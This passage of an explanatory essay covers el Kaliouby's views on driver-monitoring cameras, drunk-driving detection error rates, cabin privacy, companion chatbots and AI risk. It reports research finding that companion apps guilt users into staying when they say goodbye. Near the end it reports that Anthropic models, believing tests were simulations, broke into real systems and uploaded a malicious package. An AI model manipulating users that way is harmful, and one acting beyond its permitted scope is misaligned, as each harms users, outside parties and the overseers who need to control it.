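El Kaliouby told Fridman that she could see a path to making the sensing work, but that nobody had "really nailed" how the car should respond once it had detected something. Smart Eye supplies the estimate and suggests responses, and the carmaker decides. The responses she described ranged from a picture of a coffee cup to a warning that the car will shut down in five minutes unless the driver rests.

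A hypothetical example shows why this is so difficult. Suppose a detector monitors 10,000 trips, and the driver is drunk on 100 of them. If it catches 90% of the drunk drivers and wrongly flags 5% of the sober ones, it will give 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of its warnings will be right.

The real share of drunk trips is much lower than 1%. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving, which is about one trip in 1,800. With the same detector, only about one warning in 100 would be right. Warnings would be more accurate late on a Saturday night, when more drivers are drunk. If 10% of drivers were drunk, two thirds of the warnings would be right, so a good system should probably take account of the time.

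NHTSA says that even 99.9% accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors a year. If anything, that estimate looks low, since 0.1% of 227 billion trips is 227 million.

A coffee cup icon barely inconveniences a sober driver, so it can be worth showing even if most of the warnings are wrong. In the illustration, shutting down the cars would strand 495 sober people to stop 90 drunk ones, and some of the 495 might be on their way to a hospital. The stronger the response, the more reliable the detection has to be. Missing the other 10 drunk drivers is also a problem, because some of them may take the lack of a warning as permission to drive.

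A camera that relies on how somebody drives also has a timing problem, because it can collect evidence only once the car is moving. NHTSA thinks that preventing the car from moving is likely to work if the system detects alcohol before the trip starts, but that stopping a moving car in its lane could be dangerous.

If the camera flagged a driver as possibly drunk, a breath test could settle the question. A sober driver who was wrongly flagged would then be delayed by a minute instead of being kept from driving. Eichelberger and colleagues concluded that where high accuracy matters, none of their models would be sufficient without some such confirmation. But the US law on impaired driving calls for passive technology. NHTSA takes this to mean technology that works without any direct action by the people in the car, which would rule out having to blow into a tube.

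### What regulators require

The European Union requires cars to warn drowsy or distracted drivers, but doesn't require the cars to intervene. Its 2019 General Safety Regulation made drowsiness warnings compulsory in all new cars from July 2024. It requires distraction warnings in new models from July 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026. Above 50 km/h, the car has to warn a driver who looks away from the road for about three and a half seconds. A carmaker can estimate drowsiness from steering, but in practice needs a camera to detect where the driver is looking.

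Euro NCAP has no legal power, but carmakers want the safety stars it awards to new cars. From 2026 it asks for driver monitoring that can detect behavioural signs of intoxication, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Driver Impairment Multimodal Evaluation*.

The United States set itself a much harder task in 2021, when Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology may monitor how the person drives, measure blood alcohol or do both, so the law doesn't require a camera. The final rule was due in November 2024. In its February 2026 report, NHTSA gave no date for the rule and said that the technology, the test procedures, privacy and public acceptance all still needed work.

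Opponents call the mandate a "kill switch" and have tried to get rid of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against defunding the rule (Hoodline, 2026, *D C pushes car kill switch plan*). In July Representative Scott Perry introduced a bill to repeal the mandate, citing privacy and cost (McGreevy, 2026, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*). NHTSA had still not issued regulations by late October, according to a column hostile to the mandate (Fix, 2026, *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*).

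### Consent in a shared cabin

Affectiva's founders had agreed to work only where people clearly opt in. That rule does little to protect Europeans who buy a new car, because every new car must monitor the driver for distraction. Since the law has removed the choice, the protection has to come from limits on the data. Under the EU regulation, the required warning systems may keep only the data they need and must delete it immediately after processing, and nobody may pass it to third parties.

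The limits apply only to the compulsory warnings. A camera at the mirror could time the driver's glances under these strict rules and also supply data to a mood or entertainment feature under looser ones. The opt-in rule could still do some good if carmakers left every optional feature off until the owner turned it on.

Even then, the owner can consent only for themselves. A friend in the back seat may not know the camera is there, and a small child can't consent at all. This hardly matters for a forgotten-baby alarm if the software checks the seat and discards the image, but it matters much more for software that records what passengers do or how they seem to feel. A visible light and a physical shutter would at least let passengers know about the camera and object to it, though closing the shutter would also disable the baby alarm.

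Some systems are designed to send their findings out of the car. Smart Eye's system for commercial vehicles alerts the fleet operator, according to Work Truck's *Smart Eye Unveils Driver Monitoring System with Alcohol Detection*, so a false alarm reaches the driver's employer. Insurers would have a use for similar records from private cars. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling, without drivers' proper consent, data on where and how they drove, which could affect their insurance rates. A market for data about drivers therefore exists, although that case did not concern cabin video.

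Police could ask for the records after a crash. A log entry reading "probably impaired, 23:14" might look damning in court, though at the error rates in the illustration it would be wrong more often than right. The surest protection is not to store the entry, so that nobody can sell or demand it. But an alcohol detector that learns its owner's habits has to store something, so carmakers may have to give up some accuracy for privacy.

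### The car as a "wellness center"

El Kaliouby expected the cameras to do much more than keep people safe. If passengers in the back were falling asleep, the car could dim the lights and turn down the music. She expected the car to eventually become a "wellness center" that tracked heart rate, breathing and emotional state, and adjusted the ride to suit the driver's goals.

Dimming the lights for sleeping passengers is the easy part, because sleep is visible and a mistake harms nobody. Adjusting the cabin to somebody's mood is harder because feelings are difficult to infer, and a car that kept guessing wrong would soon be irritating. Heart rate is measurable, but many people who want to track it already wear a watch that does so all day.

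Four years later, the industry has moved towards the connected cabin she described, at least at trade shows. Smart Eye (2026) promised demonstrations for January 2026 that combined the behaviour of drivers and other occupants, with a focus on alcohol detection. Her more modest forecast, that driver monitoring was becoming a must-have, has held up much better. Carmakers work on thin margins and will pay for a camera that a law or safety rating requires, but so far they have much less reason to pay for one that dims the lights.

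## Companion robots, chatbots and AI's future

El Kaliouby's family once owned a Jibo, a talking tabletop robot with a round screen for a face. Gadgets often broke in their house without bothering her son, but when Jibo's maker ran out of money and the robot stopped working, he was so upset that she called it traumatic. She told Fridman that she had liked her son's connection with the robot, but was surprised by how strong the connection was and wondered whether she was comfortable with it.

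Adults get attached to much less sociable machines, such as the Roomba, iRobot's robot vacuum cleaner, which has no face and can't hold a conversation. An engineer who worked on it told el Kaliouby that owners name their Roombas. When one broke and the company offered a replacement, some owners refused and asked for "Rosie" to be repaired.

A companion chatbot offers friendship through conversation alone. El Kaliouby's example was Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot. She said people tell it about trouble at work, but also about domestic violence and suicide attempts. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that Xiaoice has 660 million users.

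### The film *Her*

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a depressed man called Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an AI he knows only as a voice. El Kaliouby loves the film because Samantha understands Theodore well enough to get him out of bed and to the beach. To El Kaliouby, the promise of emotion AI is software that persuades people to live better.

She was much less sure about a machine that is always there, always empathetic and never bored. She did not know how it would affect people's relationships with each other, and said of Xiaoice, "I don't know how I feel about that."

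El Kaliouby's hope and her worry both concern an AI's ability to influence someone who is attached to it. Theodore listens to Samantha because he is attached to her, and a company could use that attachment to sell him things or keep him talking. Whether he is better off depends a good deal on how the company makes money.

Samantha eventually leaves Theodore, and Fridman saw this as a strength. He would hate it if Wikipedia announced that it needed a break, but in something built purely for companionship he found the ability to leave "really powerful". El Kaliouby had never thought of that, because she had always taken the human's side. His idea has some merit, since a friend's company means more when the friend could be elsewhere. But Jibo also left el Kaliouby's son, in a way, and that did him no good. A company that programmed a companion to leave could also charge users to bring it back.

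### Why the robots failed

Fridman asked why so many robot companies fail. El Kaliouby answered that they have to build both the hardware and the software, and sell the result at a price justified by what it does. She remembered Jibo costing $700 or $800 (it went on sale at $899), which was too much for what it offered. Fridman saw no reason why a Jibo should cost more than $100. He also thought companionship didn't require arms or legs, and that a screen might be enough.

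The two spoke a few weeks after Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion. El Kaliouby had tweeted that she imagined home robots becoming as common as microwaves or toasters. A Roomba maps a home and records how often its owners clean, and she hoped this data would improve their lives as well as Amazon's product recommendations. Fridman doubted that people would trust Amazon with a camera on wheels, and she agreed that people did not quite trust even its Alexa speakers.

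Amazon abandoned its purchase of iRobot in January 2024, after European competition regulators objected. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy and agreed to a takeover by Picea, the Chinese company that made its vacuum cleaners. El Kaliouby's explanation doesn't fit iRobot very well, because the company had found a use that millions of people would pay for, but then lost many customers to cheaper competitors.

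Affectiva had supplied the emotion software for Pepper, a humanoid robot that SoftBank offered to shops, hotels and airport lounges. In 2022 el Kaliouby called Pepper very promising, though she said she did not know how it was doing. SoftBank had already stopped making it in 2020, and Aldebaran, the French company that developed it, went into receivership in 2025.

Home robots that do chores are now on sale, at prices most households can't afford. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid that costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. When NEO can't manage a chore, a remote worker can guide it with the owner's permission, seeing into the home through its cameras. El Kaliouby said on Masters of Scale in April 2026 that the leading humanoids could unload a dishwasher and fold laundry, but that they were "big and scary" and she wouldn't want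 one at home. She thought their makers were obsessed with what the robots could do and had hardly considered how people would live with them.

Companionship has moved to the screen, much as Fridman suggested. A chatbot has no motors and runs on a phone its user already owns, so it avoids the cost problem that made Jibo fail. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% of whom had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

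### Do companions improve lives?

Early evidence supported el Kaliouby's hope. In a 2024 paper, De Freitas and colleagues reported that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of use. The chatbots seemed to help mainly because users felt heard.

Longer trials have been less encouraging. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Across the whole group, loneliness fell slightly, but so did time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. People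 who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to use it, so some may have used it more because they were having a bad month.

Kirk and colleagues avoided part of this problem by randomising the chatbot's warmth. They adjusted the internal activity of one AI model to create five versions, from cold and formal to eagerly friendly, and had each of the 2,028 adults talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Compared with people who talked to the colder versions, those who talked to the friendlier ones felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship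 in future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

About 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. Compared with a cold chatbot that talked about politics, a friendly one that had emotional conversations produced an estimated one extra case of this pattern for every 11 people. The pattern is a warning sign of dependence but not enough to diagnose it. The trial used a model that is now old, but people became most attached at a moderate level of friendliness, close to that of a typical model released in 2025.

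A smaller trial bears directly on el Kaliouby's unease about a machine that is always empathetic. Researchers led by Ruo-Ning Li assigned 296 first-year students to text a random fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did improve their mood, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li suspects that people also need to give support, which a chatbot never needs from them. (The students had plenty of potential friends nearby, so a housebound person might benefit more.)

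The best case for el Kaliouby's hope comes from Flourish, a wellness app whose chatbot encourages users to connect with other people through exercises such as paying somebody a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the app to some of 486 American students for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Students with the app reported more positive feelings, and their loneliness fell slightly faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not measurably change. Since the students on the waiting list were given nothing in its place, some of the benefit may have come from having a new routine. Two of the researchers work for Flourish's maker, and a third, Julian De Freitas, holds shares in it.

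Fridman wanted a companion that could leave, but many commercial companions try to keep the user talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), an AI model posed as a user on six popular apps, chatted briefly and then said goodbye. The apps answered 37% of the 1,200 farewells with a manipulative reply, such as a guilt-inducing "You're leaving already?" or the offer of a selfie. Flourish, the app in which De Freitas has a stake, sent none. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app.

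### Two hours, or three

By the turn of 2026 el Kaliouby had made up her mind about this kind of product. She said in Masters of Scale's *AI in 2026* that many companion companies were just maximising the time people spent with their AI friends, which was "very dangerous". She argued that nobody should be able to talk to a chatbot for five hours in a row. After two hours it should tell the user to talk to a real person, but she thought companies had no incentive to build that in. She still sees a place for AI that supports somebody who is awake and worrying at two in the morning, provided that humans oversee it and it doesn't replace a therapist.

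A two-hour stop would interrupt the most extreme sessions, probably including those of some of the people in most trouble. It would have done little in the MIT and OpenAI trial, where even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured came from sessions of ten minutes or less. A rule about how a chatbot may respond to "goodbye" would affect far more users.

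California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that the companion is an AI wherever a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. The reminder is weaker than el Kaliouby's stop because it interrupts a conversation without ending it. The law also has no rule against chatbots pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye.

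### Who keeps the conversations?

Fridman said in 2022 that people should demand full control over the data a companion collects, and full transparency about it. El Kaliouby answered, "Plus one, totally agree." Both wanted users to be able to leave and delete what they had said, and both thought it mattered whether the company's leader was trustworthy.

When a login problem threatened el Kaliouby's ChatGPT account, OpenAI first told her to start again with a new one. She said on Masters of Scale that she "totally freaked out" at the thought of losing three years of conversations. OpenAI eventually restored her access. She concluded that an AI's memory of its users would become a company's best protection against competitors. She may well be right, and as an investor she has reason to look for such protection, but it works by making users reluctant to leave, as she was.

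Character.AI, a platform on which users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its user data was among the assets for sale. It had already settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the first bidder, a company one day old, offered $10 million for the app and the chats. State attorneys general said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, so the bid came to less than 50 cents an account.

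Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed it and argued that the company had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company said the service will continue and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

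If the court approves those terms, the sale will exclude minors' conversations but transfer adults' conversations to an owner they did not choose. Character.AI's promise had the same weakness as Affectiva's founding rules, since both depended on who owned the company. Giving users a right to delete their conversations before any sale, one the company could not waive, would come closer to the control el Kaliouby and Fridman had in mind.

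### Bias, takeover and the order of risks

El Kaliouby told Fridman in 2022 that she worried more about bias in AI than about AI taking over and getting rid of humanity, which is a common fear. She feared that developers were building bias into their systems and deploying them at scale, which would amplify the bias society already has. Fridman replied that a biased system is also a mirror. He said people criticise AI more rigorously than they criticise each other, so a society can learn about itself from AI's failures. El Kaliouby answered that people have to be open to looking in the mirror, and to questioning the data instead of taking it as the truth.

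Fridman's argument works when an outsider can test the system, as Lauren Rhue did when she found racial bias in expression software. But a job applicant rejected by such software sees only the rejection. Even when someone exposes the bias, the people it has already harmed don't get the jobs they lost.

El Kaliouby's main request in April 2026 was for benchmarks of emotional intelligence. She argued on Masters of Scale that the industry builds what it measures, and that so far it has mostly measured the machine equivalent of IQ. But a high score would not show that a model was good for people. She had told Fridman that emotionally intelligent leaders are better at getting people to change their behaviour, and an AI companion could use the same skill to keep a lonely user from logging off. She also proposed that companies test every new model against safety standards before release, which addresses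 that problem more directly. She most wants to see AI that connects people with each other by keeping track of whom they know and suggesting introductions, and in December 2026 she discussed its use in dating on Marketplace's *Can AI help people find love?*

In the April talk she again rejected the idea of robots taking over "in the sci-fi movie kind of Terminator kind of way". She expected robots to take over repetitive and dangerous jobs, such as welding ships. But she also agreed with the entrepreneur Arianna Huffington that humans will never be more intelligent than AI and should cultivate wisdom and intuition instead. Wisdom would not obviously keep people in charge of something more intelligent than they are.

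The serious case for worrying about loss of control starts from that premise and doesn't depend on robots. If companies give very capable systems access to computers and money, a system that pursues its task in ways nobody intended could do great damage before anyone stopped it, and some of that damage might be permanent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already described four small examples in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models had been told that their security tests were simulations, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

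There is also a good argument for el Kaliouby's ranking. Biased software and manipulative companions are harming people now, and researchers can measure the harm and often say what would reduce it. The Anthropic incidents began with a configuration error and were far less serious than a takeover, and the company found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A regulator with a small budget could reasonably start with the harms that are already happening.

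But that is an argument about what to do first, and it doesn't show that loss of control is the smaller danger. The case for treating loss of control as science fiction is also much weaker than it was in 2022. Preparation can't wait until people have been harmed, because by then it might be too late to regain control.
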